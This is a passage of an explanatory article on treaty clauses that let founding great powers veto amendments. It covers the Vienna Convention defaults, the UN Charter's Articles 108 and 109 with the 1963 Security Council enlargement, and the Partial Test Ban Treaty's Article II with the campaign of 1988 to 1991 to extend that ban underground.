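# Amendment vetoes reserved to founding parties in treaties drafted by great powers

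## How treaties are amended and what a founders' veto adds

The *Partial Test Ban Treaty* (1963) forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Any party may propose an amendment, but none passes without the votes of the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union, however many other parties support it. A conference met in January 1991 to consider extending the ban to underground tests. *Unfinished Business*, a history of the test ban from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, reports that the Americans and the British had already made clear that they would block the change.

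A founders' veto is a treaty rule under which no amendment can take effect without the consent of named founding states, or of a class of states that the drafters defined to include them. A state whose refusal alone stops an amendment is a veto holder. Great powers have written such rules into several treaties that they then opened to other states, including the Charter of the United Nations, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Antarctic Treaty. Other treaties have an equal veto, which lets any party block an amendment, and many have no veto. Draft treaties on the most capable AI systems raise the same choice, though states have not yet concluded one.

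### The steps of an amendment

Amendment clauses differ a good deal, so it helps to follow one procedure from start to finish. The 2000 protocol on children in armed conflict, which supplements the Convention on the Rights of the Child, gives no party a veto over amendments. The United Nations reproduces the protocol's amendment clause in a handbook on the final clauses of treaties.

Any party to the protocol may propose an amendment by sending it to the UN Secretary-General, who acts as depositary, keeping the treaty's official papers and notifying the parties of each step. The Secretary-General circulates the text and asks whether the parties want a conference, which meets if at least a third of them say yes within four months. A majority of the parties present and voting there can adopt the amendment, which then needs the UN General Assembly's approval. Adoption fixes the text but does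 not yet bind anyone. States then ratify the amendment, or formally consent to it, usually after their legislatures have agreed. Once two thirds of the parties have accepted it, the amendment enters into force, or takes legal effect, but under this protocol only for the states that accepted it.

A government can vote for an amendment at a conference and never ratify it, because its legislature refuses or never takes the matter up. In treaty law, ratification is only the international act, typically the deposit of a signed document, but many constitutions require a domestic body to approve the treaty first.

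Many treaties also contain a quicker procedure for technical changes to annexes, definitions or numerical limits. One example is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which the United Nations recommends as a model of clear drafting. The treaty, which has not entered into force, would ban nuclear tests everywhere, including underground. Under its terms, an administrative or technical change to certain annexes passes if the executive council recommends it and no party objects within 90 days. A party's silence therefore counts as agreement, whereas in ordinary ratification it counts as not agreeing.

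### The default rule in the Vienna Convention

The 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* codifies how states make, change and end treaties. Its rules on amendment, in Articles 39 to 41, apply where a treaty has no amendment clause or an incomplete one.

Article 39 allows the parties to amend a treaty by agreement and deliberately does not require all of them to agree. States negotiated the Convention from the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966), whose commentary explains that treaties had acquired so many parties that unanimous amendment had become practically impossible. States had already worked around this problem in 1906, when they replaced the 1864 Geneva Convention on wounded soldiers with a new one that applied between the states that ratified it and left the 1864 text in force for the rest.

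Article 40 makes that practice a general rule. Every party must be notified of a proposal to amend the treaty for all parties, and has the right to take part in the decision and the negotiation. The International Law Commission insisted on this while admitting that groups of states had often revised treaties without consulting the others. The right to take part does not allow a party to block an amendment. However, the amendment binds only the states that become parties to it, and the old text continues to apply between a state that accepts it and a state that does not.

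Suppose Kenya and Peru ratify an amendment and Norway does not. Kenya and Peru then apply the new text to each other and the old text in their dealings with Norway. If Japan joins the treaty later and does not say otherwise, it is bound by the new text towards Kenya and Peru and by the old text towards Norway.

One of the default rules resembles a veto for every negotiating state, but it matters little in practice. Article 39 applies the Convention's rules on making treaties to amendments, and under Article 24 an agreement that sets no condition for its own entry into force needs the consent of every negotiating state. However, the states that draw up an amendment can require fewer consents in its text, and at an international conference two thirds of the states present and voting can adopt that text. According to the United Nations, the unanimity default has never applied to any treaty deposited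 with the Secretary-General.

Article 41 allows two or more parties to change the treaty between themselves alone if the treaty provides for it. They may also do so if the treaty does not prohibit it, provided that the change leaves the other parties' rights and obligations untouched and does not concern a provision on which the purpose of the whole treaty depends. In either case they must normally notify the other parties of their intention. The International Law Commission gave the example of a side agreement that modifies the substance of a disarmament treaty, which would fail these conditions, so two parties to a weapons ban could not release each other from it. A side agreement to accept stricter limits would probably be allowed, since it is hard to see how it would harm the other parties' rights or defeat the purpose of the ban.

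States can also change a treaty informally, by applying it for years in a way the text does not provide for. The Commission thought such practice could modify a treaty if it showed the agreement of the parties as a whole, and drafted an article to that effect. The Convention has no such article among its rules on amendment, and mentions later practice only as a guide to interpretation.

All of this applies only "unless the treaty otherwise provides". A founders' veto is one way of providing otherwise.

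### What the veto adds to ordinary consent

Under the default rule, any party can decline to ratify an amendment and continue under the old text. A great power therefore does not need a founders' veto to avoid new obligations. The veto lets it stop the other parties from amending the treaty among themselves. If a hundred states ratify a stricter rule and one founder refuses, the amendment does not enter into force for any of them.

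Treaties with a founders' veto often also drop the default rule that an amendment binds only the parties that accept it. Under Article II of the *Partial Test Ban Treaty*, an amendment enters into force for all parties once a majority has ratified it, including the three founders, which the treaty calls the Original Parties. An ordinary party can therefore be bound by an amendment it voted against. It can then escape the obligation only by leaving the treaty on three months' notice, if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. In this treaty, the veto lets the founders block amendments for everyone and also preserves their own protection against being bound without consent, which the other parties have given up.

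| Amendment rule | A founder refuses | Another party refuses | What the willing states can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention default | It keeps the old text | It keeps the old text | Amend the treaty among themselves |
| Equal veto | The amendment fails | The amendment fails | Nothing without every party |
| Founders' veto, amendment binds only those that ratify | The amendment fails | It keeps the old text | Amend among themselves if every founder agrees |
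| Founders' veto, amendment binds all | The amendment fails | The amendment binds it anyway if enough others ratify | Amend for everyone if every founder agrees |

One good reason to make amendments bind every party is that otherwise two versions of the same treaty apply at once, which is absurd for some subjects. The United Nations gives the example of the committee that monitors the Convention on the Rights of the Child. A 1995 amendment raised the committee's membership from ten experts to eighteen and entered into force in 2002, after two thirds of the parties had accepted it. Under the Convention's text, the amendment bound only those parties, so the committee would have had eighteen members for some states and ten for the others. The parties solved the problem by treating the amendment as binding on all of them.

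When a majority can change an organisation's rules for all its members, every member has a fair reason to want a safeguard, but a founders' veto gives one only to a few. Its defenders therefore need another reason for reserving it to the founders, such as their greater responsibilities or the likelihood that they would not have joined without it.

The committee also shows that a founders' veto is hardest to escape when a treaty governs a shared body. If a treaty consists of promises between states, the states that want more can sign a second treaty. The test ban's amendment clause does not stop fifty countries from promising each other not to test underground, but those countries cannot give themselves eight extra seats on a shared council. Even where a second treaty is possible, it may achieve little, because a promise among states without nuclear weapons does not restrict the states that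 test them.

### Three questions for every amendment clause

Amendment clauses that give founders a veto differ mainly in who holds the veto, at which step it operates, and whether an amendment, once in force, binds states that did not ratify it.

A treaty may name the states that hold the veto or define them as a class. Named holders stay the same however power shifts after the signing, while a class can grow or change its membership, depending on how the drafters defined it. A broad class may include states that had no part in the founding.

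To veto an amendment at adoption, a delegation must vote publicly, on a known date, against a text that other states want. A government with a veto over ratification can block the amendment by not ratifying it. It can praise the amendment, send it to its legislature and wait, and unless the clause sets a deadline, there is no clear point at which delay becomes refusal. The test ban gives the Original Parties a veto at both steps, since all of them must vote for an amendment and all must ratify it. Under Article 108 of the UN Charter, the permanent members of the Security Council have no special vote when the General Assembly adopts an amendment, but it cannot take effect until all of them ratify it.

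The value of a veto to a founder depends on whether amendments bind states that do not ratify them. If they do, a founder without a veto could have new duties imposed on it. If amendments bind only the states that ratify them, a founder can already avoid new duties by not ratifying, so the veto only gives it power over other states.

### Why the number of veto holders matters

Each additional veto holder makes amendment harder, and the effect compounds. If each veto holder independently accepts a given amendment with probability p, the chance that all k accept is p^k. The table uses p = 0.8, so each veto holder is fairly likely to accept.

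| Veto holders (k) | Chance that all consent, if independent | Chance that all consent, for any pattern of dependence | p that each needs for an even chance, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.40 to 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0 to 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 35 | 0.0004 | 0 to 0.80 | 0.98 |

If each veto holder independently has an 80% chance of favouring an amendment, the amendment has about an even chance of passing with three veto holders and about a one in three chance with five. With thirty-five, it passes about once in 2,500 attempts. If a hundred parties with the same probability of support vote under a two-thirds majority rule instead, the amendment passes more than 99% of the time.

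The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty provides a rough check on the arithmetic, though the example concerns entry into force, not amendment. The treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it. Thirty years after it opened for signature, nine of the required ratifications are still missing, so it is not in force even though the other 35 states make up 80 per cent of the list.

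The formula's weak point is its assumption that veto holders decide independently, because states watch each other. If all the veto holders always made the same decision, the chance that no one vetoes an amendment would be 0.8 however many there were, which is the top of the range in the table. The bottom of the range is for the case where no two ever refuse the same amendment. Since each refuses one in five, two veto holders would then block 40 per cent of amendments and five would block them all.

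Alliances between veto holders raise the chance that all of them will agree towards the top of its range. At the 1991 conference the United States and the United Kingdom cast the only two votes against keeping the amendment under consideration. Hansard (1991), the record of the British Parliament, shows that Lord Jenkins of Putney asked the government why its delegates had voted with the Americans, and the minister answered that a different forum suited the subject better. The two countries also shared a material interest, since UNIDIR notes that Britain depended on the American test site in Nevada. Treating their decisions as independent, with a joint chance of 0.64, would probably make agreement look less likely than it was. Rivalries lower the chance, because a state may distrust an amendment simply because its adversary wants it. A group of veto holders that contains both allies and rivals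 behaves more like two blocs than like k separate states, and p^k can be too high or too low.

The formula also treats the text as fixed. In a real negotiation, the sponsors rewrite a proposal to win over the state that is holding out, which raises p, and that state knows it can ask for something in return. The value of p also varies between amendments. A change in reporting dates may trouble nobody, but an amendment that would take a privilege away from the veto holders has a p close to zero for each of them, so it hardly matters whether there are two or thirty-five.

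## The UN Charter: five permanent members and the enlargement of the Security Council

The League of Nations, which the victors of the First World War set up to keep the peace, already had a version of the founders' veto. Under Article 26 of its founding treaty, the *Covenant of the League of Nations*, which UN Geneva reproduces, an amendment took effect only after every state on the League's Council and a majority of the states in its Assembly had ratified it. The Council seated the "Principal Allied and Associated Powers" (the United States, the British Empire, France, Italy and Japan) and four other states elected by the Assembly. Belgium, Brazil, Spain and Greece held the first elected seats. An elected member such as Greece could block an amendment as easily as France could, but only while it sat on the Council.

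A League member that declared its dissent from an amendment was not bound by it, but had to leave the organisation. The later Vienna default would let such a member stay under the old text. Dissatisfaction with the League's arrangement came early, and in October 1921 the Assembly passed several resolutions amending the Covenant. *Proposed Amendments to the Covenant of the League of Nations* lists a new method of amendment among them.

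### Articles 108 and 109 of the Charter

The UN Charter gives the great powers a veto over amendments but gives none to the elected members of the Security Council. Article 108, in the United Nations' *Chapter XVIII*, sets out two steps. First, two thirds of the members of the General Assembly, where every state has one vote, must adopt the amendment. The count covers all members, so an abstention hurts a proposal as much as a vote against it. Two thirds of the members, "including all the permanent members of the Security Council", must then ratify it. The amendment then binds every member, including those that opposed it. With 193 members, each step now requires the support of 129 states.

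Article 23, not Article 108, names the permanent members, and its list still reads Republic of China, France, Union of Soviet Socialist Republics, United Kingdom and United States. Removing a state from that list or removing the veto from Article 108 would require an amendment, so none of the five can lose its veto over amendments without its own consent. The Charter sets no deadline for ratifying amendments.

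Article 109 provides a second route, a general conference to review the whole Charter. Two thirds of the Assembly's members and any nine members of the Security Council can call one, so a permanent member's vote counts for no more than an elected member's. Each state has one vote at the conference, which makes recommendations by a two-thirds majority. But each permanent member can still block a change, because a recommendation takes effect only when two thirds of the members, again including all five permanent ones, have ratified it.

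In 1945 the Security Council had eleven members, and calling a conference to review the Charter required seven of their votes. The five permanent members could block a conference by all voting against it, because the six elected members were one vote short. Today the Council has ten elected members and the threshold is nine, so the elected members could provide the required Council votes without any of the permanent five.

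### The bargain at San Francisco

Fifty governments negotiated the final text at San Francisco between April and June 1945. The permanent members' veto over amendments accompanied their better-known veto in Article 27, which lets any of them block most Security Council decisions. *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* (2024) describes long debates over whether the Council veto should exist, how far it should reach and which states should have it, and presents the outcome as avoidable. According to Finkelstein's *Reviewing the United Nations Charter*, most delegations resented the implication that they were permanently inferior and feared that the text let the great powers use the veto too widely. Peace Magazine's *Article 109 Coalition* names Australia, Canada, Ecuador, Costa Rica and Iran as leaders of the opposition.

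The great powers replied that there would be no Charter without the veto. They argued that if the Council acted against the determined opposition of a permanent member, it would risk a war between the states that were supposed to keep the peace. This is a serious argument for a veto over the use of force but a weaker one for a veto over amendments, most of which have nothing to do with sending troops. Without the amendment veto, however, the other members could have voted away the veto in the Council. Several Latin American states abstained on Article 27, which allowed it to pass, and their delegates later objected to the suggestion that they had given in to pressure.

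The objectors won a promise that the question would come up again. Under Article 109(3), if no review conference had met before the Assembly's tenth annual session, the proposal to call one would automatically go on that session's agenda. A simple majority of the Assembly's members and any seven members of the Council could then approve it. John Foster Dulles, a member of the American delegation, later acknowledged that the Charter could not have won acceptance without a provision for review. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Momentum Finally to Change the UN Charter*, which quotes him, states that the Charter was accepted on condition that a conference would meet within ten years. Article 109(3) guaranteed only an agenda item and an easier vote.

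At the UN General Assembly's tenth session, in 1955, Iraq's delegate said his country had promoted the idea of a Charter review every year for the past five years. The Assembly approved a review conference in principle but set no date, and it left the arrangements to a committee of all member states. In August 1963 the committee was still reporting that international circumstances were not favourable, and no review conference has ever met.

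### The vote of December 1963

Indonesia's delegate recalled at the UN General Assembly's *1285th Plenary Meeting* (1963) that early discussion of Charter review had been mainly about the veto. As former colonies joined during the 1950s, most members turned their attention to the size of the Security Council and of the Economic and Social Council, the UN body for development and social questions.

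By 1963 the UN had grown from 51 members to 113, but the Security Council still had only six elected seats. In 1945 there was one elected seat for roughly every eight states without a permanent seat, and by 1963 there was one for every eighteen. African and Asian states now made up more than half the membership, but two of the six elected seats went to Africa and Asia, and Asia shared a third seat with Eastern Europe.

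On 17 December 1963 the Assembly voted on an amendment to add four elected seats to the Council, which would increase its membership from eleven to fifteen, and to raise the majority needed for a decision from seven votes to nine. An accompanying resolution assigned five of the ten elected seats to Africa and Asia, two to Latin America, two to Western European and other states, and one to Eastern Europe. That distribution is not part of the Charter, so the Assembly can change it without an amendment.

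The Soviet Union and France asked for a delay. Syria proposed adjourning the debate until later that day so that the parties could talk. Ethiopia's delegate objected that African states had already spent more than six weeks negotiating and wanted to see how everyone voted, and Syria withdrew the motion. The United Arab Republic, as Egypt then called itself, argued that the Assembly should vote at once and win over the permanent members afterwards. Ghana also refused to back down and appealed to the great powers to make ratification possible.

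The amendment passed by 97 votes to 11, with 4 abstentions. In the roll call, France and the Soviet Union voted against, and the United Kingdom, the United States, Portugal and South Africa abstained. The Republic of China was the only permanent member to vote in favour. Its government had lost the mainland in 1949 and ruled from Taiwan, but still held China's seat. A companion amendment, which raised the Economic and Social Council from 18 members to 27, passed by 96 votes to 11, with 5 abstentions, as the Republic of China abstained this time.

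| Permanent member | Vote on enlarging the Security Council, December 1963 | Ratification, 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Against | 10 February |
| United Kingdom | Abstained | 4 June |
| Republic of China | For | 2 August |
| France | Against | 24 August |
| United States | Abstained | 31 August |

The Soviet delegate, Nikolai Fedorenko, said that his government supported more seats for Africa and Asia but that the Charter could not lawfully change without the People's Republic of China, which governed the mainland. He said Beijing had told the Soviet ambassador that it preferred to redistribute the existing seats. Albania's delegate accused him of distorting the Chinese position and read out a report from China's state news agency that Beijing had merely refused to commit itself while it remained outside the UN. Indonesia then quoted a September 1963 letter in which China called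 the enlargement and its own seat separate matters that "need not be bundled together".

After the vote, Fedorenko announced that no permanent member had supported the amendment. The official record shows that the delegation in China's seat had voted for it, but Moscow did not accept that this delegation represented China. A treaty can therefore give a state a veto without settling which government may use it.

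France's delegate hoped to see both councils enlarged, but thought that a decision without unanimous support would delay enlargement and disturb the "delicate equilibrium" on which the Charter rested.

The Americans gave more than one explanation for abstaining, all recorded in *United Nations Charter Amendments* (1965), the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's hearings on ratification. President Johnson wrote that the United States had wanted to keep its freedom of action while it studied the details. Secretary of State Dean Rusk wrote that agreement on the numbers had come too late for proper consultation, and told the senators in person that the government had abstained mainly because it had not had time to consult the Senate. The committee's chairman, J. William Fulbright, called this unusual deference and said he had never heard of it before.

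### Why all five ratified

The amendment entered into force on 31 August 1965, the day the United States ratified it, a little over 20 months after the vote and one day before the Assembly's target date. The ratification dates in the United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27 and 61 of the Charter* show that most of that time was ordinary legislative delay rather than an effect of the veto. Jamaica was the first state to ratify, in March 1964. Rusk put the number required at 76. The total reached 76 on 4 June 1965, when Britain and Japan ratified, counting Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia, which have since dissolved and are missing from the register's main list. After that, only the ratifications of the Republic of China, France and the United States were still needed, and the last of them came about twelve and a half weeks later.

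More than 90 members eventually ratified the amendment enlarging the Council. Portugal and South Africa are still not listed as having ratified it, but they, like all other members, have been subject to the enlarged Council since its new members took their seats on 1 January 1966.

The Soviet Union was the first permanent member to act. The New Zealand Press Association's *Enlarged Council* (1964) reported from Moscow in December that the Presidium of the Supreme Soviet had approved the change, a year after Fedorenko had called it unlawful. Rusk told the senators that Moscow had not explained its decision, and guessed that it was thinking of its standing with African and Asian governments. The legal objection had also lost its force, because Beijing had announced that it would not object to the amendments even if they were made before it regained China's seat. When the Republic of China ratified,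 the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and Hungary declared that ratification void but also noted Beijing's statement. The amendment took effect although the permanent members disagreed about who had ratified it for China.

In March 1965, a British minister told Parliament that the steps needed for ratification were under way (Hansard 1965). France's reasons are harder to document. It had said all along that it favoured enlargement, and by late August a refusal would have left it nearly alone in blocking a change that most of the world had ratified. The Heritage Foundation's *A Narrow Path to Reforming the U.N. Security Council* attributes the permanent members' change of position to political dynamics and the growing influence of the new members.

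The American case is the best recorded, and Rusk's testimony dealt much more with seats and votes than with fairness. He assured the committee that the amendments left the American veto as it was. If they failed, he said, African and Asian states would not accept the "so-called gentlemen's agreement" of 1945 on who got the elected seats, and would try to take the existing ones. They could do this without amending the Charter, because the Assembly fills elected seats by a two-thirds vote. With 61 of 114 members, they were too few to elect a candidate alone, but they could block any other candidate.

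This struggle had already begun by December 1964, when the Assembly split a single vacancy between Jordan for one year and Mali for the next. According to the United Nations account of that election, both would serve full two-year terms if the Council's enlargement received enough ratifications during 1965.

Senator Bourke Hickenlooper worried that the new distribution favoured the Communist states and Asia at Latin America's expense. Rusk answered that if the Western Europeans and Latin Americans voted with the United States, only one African or Asian vote would be needed to reach nine. To block a decision without using the veto, the United States would need the Western Europeans and one Latin American state. His figures are correct if the Republic of China also voted with the United States. Four permanent members, two other Western states and two Latin American states make eight votes,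 and seven refusals out of fifteen are enough to block a decision. Rusk concluded that the enlargement would not turn voting in the Council against American interests.

The vote at adoption was a poor guide to what the veto holders would do. Only one of the five voted for the amendment, but all five ratified it, because the sponsors had left the permanent members' privileges alone and because refusing had political drawbacks. The General Assembly also added pressure. Once 97 states had voted for a text and set a deadline for ratification, governments that had abstained to keep their options open had to decide whether to ratify.

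### The other amendments

Two more amendments are in force, according to the United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27, 61, 109*. The Assembly adopted the first in December 1965 to raise the number of Council votes needed to call a review conference from seven to nine. The 1963 amendments had made the same change in Article 27 but not in Article 109. The correction took until June 1968 to enter into force, longer than the enlargement had taken. The threshold in Article 109(3) is still seven, because the UN considered that the Assembly and the Council had already acted on that paragraph in 1955. The second amendment, which the Assembly adopted in 1971, doubled the Economic and Social Council from 27 members to 54 and entered into force in September 1973.

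Every successful amendment to the Charter has changed the number of seats or the number of votes required for a decision, and none has altered the permanent members' seats or vetoes.

### Two accounts of why weaker states accept such terms

G. John Ikenberry, a political scientist, argues in *After Victory* (2001) that the winners of a great war have a reason to restrain themselves. If they bind their power in institutions that give weaker states a voice, those states will accept the new order, and it may last after the winners have declined. Lloyd Gruber, in *Ruling the World* (2000), is more skeptical of apparent consent. When strong states can go ahead without the others, weak states lose the option of keeping the status quo. They may then join an arrangement that leaves them worse off than they were, because staying out would be worse still.

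The San Francisco conference partly supports Ikenberry's argument. If Dulles was right, the great powers needed the smaller states' acceptance and had to offer something in return. They also accepted a limit on themselves, since the five cannot amend the Charter without two thirds of the membership. But they conceded little, because the review clause did not require anyone to hold a review conference, and each permanent member could reject whatever one proposed.

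The resentment that Finkelstein reports is what Gruber would expect, but the great powers' threat does not quite match his mechanism. They said there would be no Charter without the veto, and having no Charter would have left the smaller states roughly where they already were. Gruber's account requires the five to have been able and willing to build an organisation without the others. They could perhaps have continued their wartime alliance, but it would have lacked the broad membership they wanted. His account fits the later members better. More than half of the states in the Assembly in December 1963 had joined after the bargain, when the UN would exist whether or not they joined, and they could accept the Charter as it stood or stay outside.

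Something like Gruber's mechanism worked against the strong in the enlargement. African and Asian states could take over elected seats through ordinary elections, without the permanent members' agreement, so the old distribution could not last. Governments whose allies held those seats were better off with an amendment. Ikenberry's account is compatible with this explanation, and it fits Johnson's statement to the Senate that the councils needed the confidence of the wider membership to be effective. The episode cannot show how much restraint the permanent members would accept, because they gave up so little. A fair test would be an amendment that took something from them, and no such amendment has reached ratification.

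### Council reform and the Article 109 campaign in 2026

The Security Council has had fifteen members since 1966, although the UN has gained another 79 states since the Senate's hearings. Governments have discussed a further enlargement for decades, most recently in a standing process called the intergovernmental negotiations. In 2020, the Institute for China-America Studies found that none of the five permanent members opposed adding permanent seats, though they agreed on little else. It described Russia, the United States and probably China as reluctant to give up their privileges and as slowing the talks down. A permanent member can support expansion in general without giving anything up while the others are unable to agree on a text.

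This deadlock has revived interest in the review conference. In 2026 Foreign Policy In Focus published the campaigners' argument that the conference is an unfulfilled promise from San Francisco and that the five permanent members cannot veto either the decision to hold it or its proceedings. ShahrYar Sharei makes a related argument in *Reviving Article 109*, written for the 81st anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. He calls the clause dormant and notes that governments signed the Charter six weeks before the bombing. The Stimson Center's *Negotiation Process-Design Is Key for Article 109 UN Charter Review* discusses how to organise a review, partly so that states do not repeat the failure of 1955, but takes no position on whether a review would help.

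The campaign is right that 129 states in the Assembly and nine in the Council would be enough to call a conference. The difficulty is that all five permanent members would then have to ratify its recommendations. A proposal for more elected seats might proceed as in 1963, when the Assembly voted for enlargement by a large majority and the permanent members came to accept it later. To limit the veto, each permanent member would have to ratify a reduction in its own power. The states that wanted enlargement in the 1960s could threaten to take the existing elected seats instead, but the Assembly has no power to remove a veto by a vote.

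## The Partial Test Ban Treaty: three named states and the 1991 attempt at amendment

The states that wanted a larger Security Council could adopt their amendment to the UN Charter in December 1963 and win over the permanent members afterwards. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, signed four months earlier, does not allow this, because its founders can veto an amendment at the conference as well as at ratification. In 1991 a large group of states tried to amend the treaty to ban the underground nuclear explosions that the Americans and the British still wanted to carry out. The Charter's history includes no comparably serious attempt to take away an activity that veto holders valued.

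### Article II step by step

Any party can propose an amendment by sending the text to the three Original Parties, which act as the treaty's depositaries and must circulate it. If at least a third of the parties then request a conference, the depositaries must convene one and invite all parties, even if one of the Original Parties opposes the amendment.

An amendment needs the conference votes of a majority of all the parties, not just of those that vote, including all three Original Parties. It binds every party once a majority of all the parties, again including the three Original Parties, has ratified it, according to the treaty text reproduced in NTI's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space* (1963).

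Suppose the treaty has 120 parties, close to its membership in 1991. An amendment needs 61 votes, including those of all three founders, so the founders need the support of 58 of the other 117 parties, or about half. If 119 states vote for an amendment and Britain votes against it, it fails. If the three founders and 58 others ratify it, it binds the remaining 59, even if they all voted against it.

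The rule that an amendment binds every party would matter most if the parties wanted to relax the ban. Under the Vienna Convention's default rule, a state that refused to accept a relaxation could hold the founders to the old text. Permission from the other parties to set off an explosion in the atmosphere would be of little use if the explosion still breached an obligation to that state, so a single refusal might have kept it illegal. Article II removes that obstacle once a majority agrees, and the American negotiators had such a relaxation in mind in July 1963.

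### The Moscow negotiations of July 1963

The treaty took less than two weeks to negotiate. Averell Harriman led the American delegation in Moscow, Lord Hailsham led the British one, and Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, spoke for the Soviet Union. The Americans and the British brought a joint draft that called for the consent of all three governments in two articles. One would have allowed nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals, if all three agreed. That article also contained a more complicated alternative, which the delegations had not yet presented. The other article required amendments to have the agreement of the three and a two-thirds vote by the other parties.

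In *Telegram 186 from Moscow, July 17*, Harriman reported that Gromyko immediately accepted the amendment veto. Gromyko did not object to requiring unanimity among the three states and was willing to discuss how the other parties would vote. He rejected the article on peaceful explosions, arguing that the ban already left every state free to explode devices underground and that a further exception would lower the treaty's value in the public's eyes.

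Hailsham pointed out that the Soviet Union had nothing to fear from an exception that required its own consent. Gromyko replied that the provision would weaken the agreement whoever controlled it. Hailsham also doubted that engineers would gain much from being free to explode devices underground, since a large excavation would release radioactive material into the open. Harriman added that Americans had high hopes for such projects and that leaving them out would make it harder to win the votes of two thirds of the Senate.

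By 22 July the Americans had given up the article on peaceful nuclear explosions but still wanted a way to allow them later. According to the State Department's *Telegram 271 from Moscow, July 22*, Harriman had spoken the previous day with Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, who talked of new canals and of reversing the flow of a river. The Americans had considered a second canal across the isthmus of Panama. Harriman wanted the record to show that any party could later propose such a project through the amendment article, with the agreement of all the Original Parties. Gromyko accepted this and said that the Soviet position on peaceful explosions concerned the present treaty and did not prejudge the future.

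Gromyko then asked whether amendments should need two thirds of the parties or a simple majority. Harriman preferred a simple majority because it would make it easier for the three governments "to accomplish what they wished". Gromyko had no objection. In a treaty with 120 parties, a simple majority meant the three governments needed the support of 58 other states, rather than the 77 needed for two thirds.

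The American interest in peaceful explosions therefore explains part of Article II but not the veto. The draft of 17 July already contained the veto, alongside a separate article that would have dealt with peaceful explosions without any amendment. After that article was dropped, the amendment clause became the means of dealing with them, and Harriman wanted the clause to be easy to use. His preference for a low majority makes sense for a government that expected to propose amendments with the other two founders' support.

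Neither telegram contains a reason for the veto itself, probably because all three delegations represented future veto holders and didn't need one. At San Francisco in 1945 the smaller states could at least argue about the great powers' privileges, but the hundred or so governments that later joined the test ban received Article II as a finished text. Hailsham's remark about peaceful explosions suggests that each of the three wanted protection against the other two. In 1963 a Soviet diplomat had more reason to worry about an Anglo-American majority than about Indonesia or Peru.

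The withdrawal clause, the only way for an outvoted party to escape an amendment, also came from the founders' worries about other states. Gromyko at first opposed it. Harriman insisted because the United States might want to resume testing if China began, and Gromyko himself had said that Moscow would reconsider its position if France kept testing.

At the 22 July meeting the delegations also settled how a complete ban would come about. Gromyko wanted the article on prohibited explosions to make clear that a future comprehensive treaty would cover all of them. After a recess, he accepted Anglo-American wording that allows for "a Treaty resulting in the permanent banning of all nuclear test explosions", including those underground. The founders thus expected to end underground testing by a new treaty and thought of amendment as a way to permit explosions for digging canals. Twenty-five years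 later, other states tried to use the amendment clause to ban underground tests.

### The Senate and the American veto

Harriman told Gromyko that he could now say that a party could request an amendment and that the Soviet Union had agreed to consider it, without prior commitment. He was thinking of an audience at home. According to the State Department's *July 1963*, a list of the negotiating papers, his statement to the Senate came up in a private meeting with Gromyko three days later.

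The administration's formal explanation of the ban on peaceful explosions differed from what had happened in Moscow. Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* quotes a report to President Kennedy in which George Ball, the acting secretary of state, wrote that the treaty prohibited them because they were hard to tell from weapon tests "without additional controls". This technical argument is reasonable, but Gromyko had not made it on 17 July, and the explanation left out that the American delegation had tried to obtain an exception.

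In *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, Kennedy (1963) called the treaty the first concrete result of eighteen years of American efforts to limit the arms race, and hoped for further measures. The Foreign Relations Committee approved it 16 to 1, though Time reported that several senators in the majority had reserved the right to change their minds. NZPA-Reuter's *Senate Begins Debate* reported that when the full debate opened on 9 September, Kennedy agreed to reassure Congress that the treaty would not halt American atomic development.

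Article II gave the senators a firmer guarantee than any presidential statement. American ratification needs two thirds of the Senate, so 34 of 100 senators can stop a change that the president and every other party support. Without the founders' veto, an amendment could have bound the United States with no Senate vote, and it is hard to imagine the Senate accepting that. This is probably the best defence of the American veto, although it would apply equally to any country whose constitution gives its legislature a say over treaties.

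### The campaign for an amendment, 1988 to 1990

Underground testing continued for decades after 1963, and talks on ending it failed. By August 1988 Parliamentarians for Global Action, an organisation of elected legislators from many countries, had persuaded Indonesia, Mexico, Peru, Sri Lanka, Venezuela and Yugoslavia to propose an amendment to the treaty. It would have extended the partial ban to underground explosions, making it complete. A British research group, the Verification Technology Information Centre, drew up a protocol on checking compliance, which the sponsors attached to the amendment.

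The sponsors next needed requests for a conference from a third of the parties, or about 40 states. Rebecca Johnson, who wrote the UNIDIR history, says that the parliamentarians spent the next two years collecting them, but they may have needed less time. In December 1989, sixteen months after the proposal, the UN General Assembly (1989) was already recommending dates for the conference, with a preparatory meeting and a first session in mid-1990 and a second session in January 1991. It also recommended that the parties divide the costs according to the UN's budget scale. The United States, which did not want the conference, would therefore pay the largest share.

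The resolution passed by 127 votes to 2, with 22 abstentions. vLex's *Two-session conference on conversion of partial-test-ban treaty asked by Assembly* identifies the two opponents as the United Kingdom and the United States. They objected to both a comprehensive ban itself and the use of Article II to obtain one. Britain was planning at least three more tests for the warhead of its new Trident missile. According to a United Nations record, its delegate told a General Assembly committee in November 1991 that some underground tests would remain necessary to keep British weapons "safe, effective and up to date".

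The Soviet Union took the other side, and still supported a comprehensive ban when the parties to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty reviewed that treaty in September 1990. Mikhail Gorbachev had stopped Soviet tests for 19 months from August 1985, but no other nuclear power followed. The review conference ended without a final document because the United States would not accept a sentence committing it to negotiate a test ban. Britain had agreed to a compromise text at the last minute, but Mexico, one of the six sponsors of the test ban amendment, refused to weaken the sentence any further.

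Four months before the conference met, one of the three veto holders supported the amendment's aim and two opposed it. France and China, the other two nuclear powers of the time, had never joined the Partial Test Ban Treaty, so they had no veto over the amendment and it could not have bound them.

### The conference of January 1991

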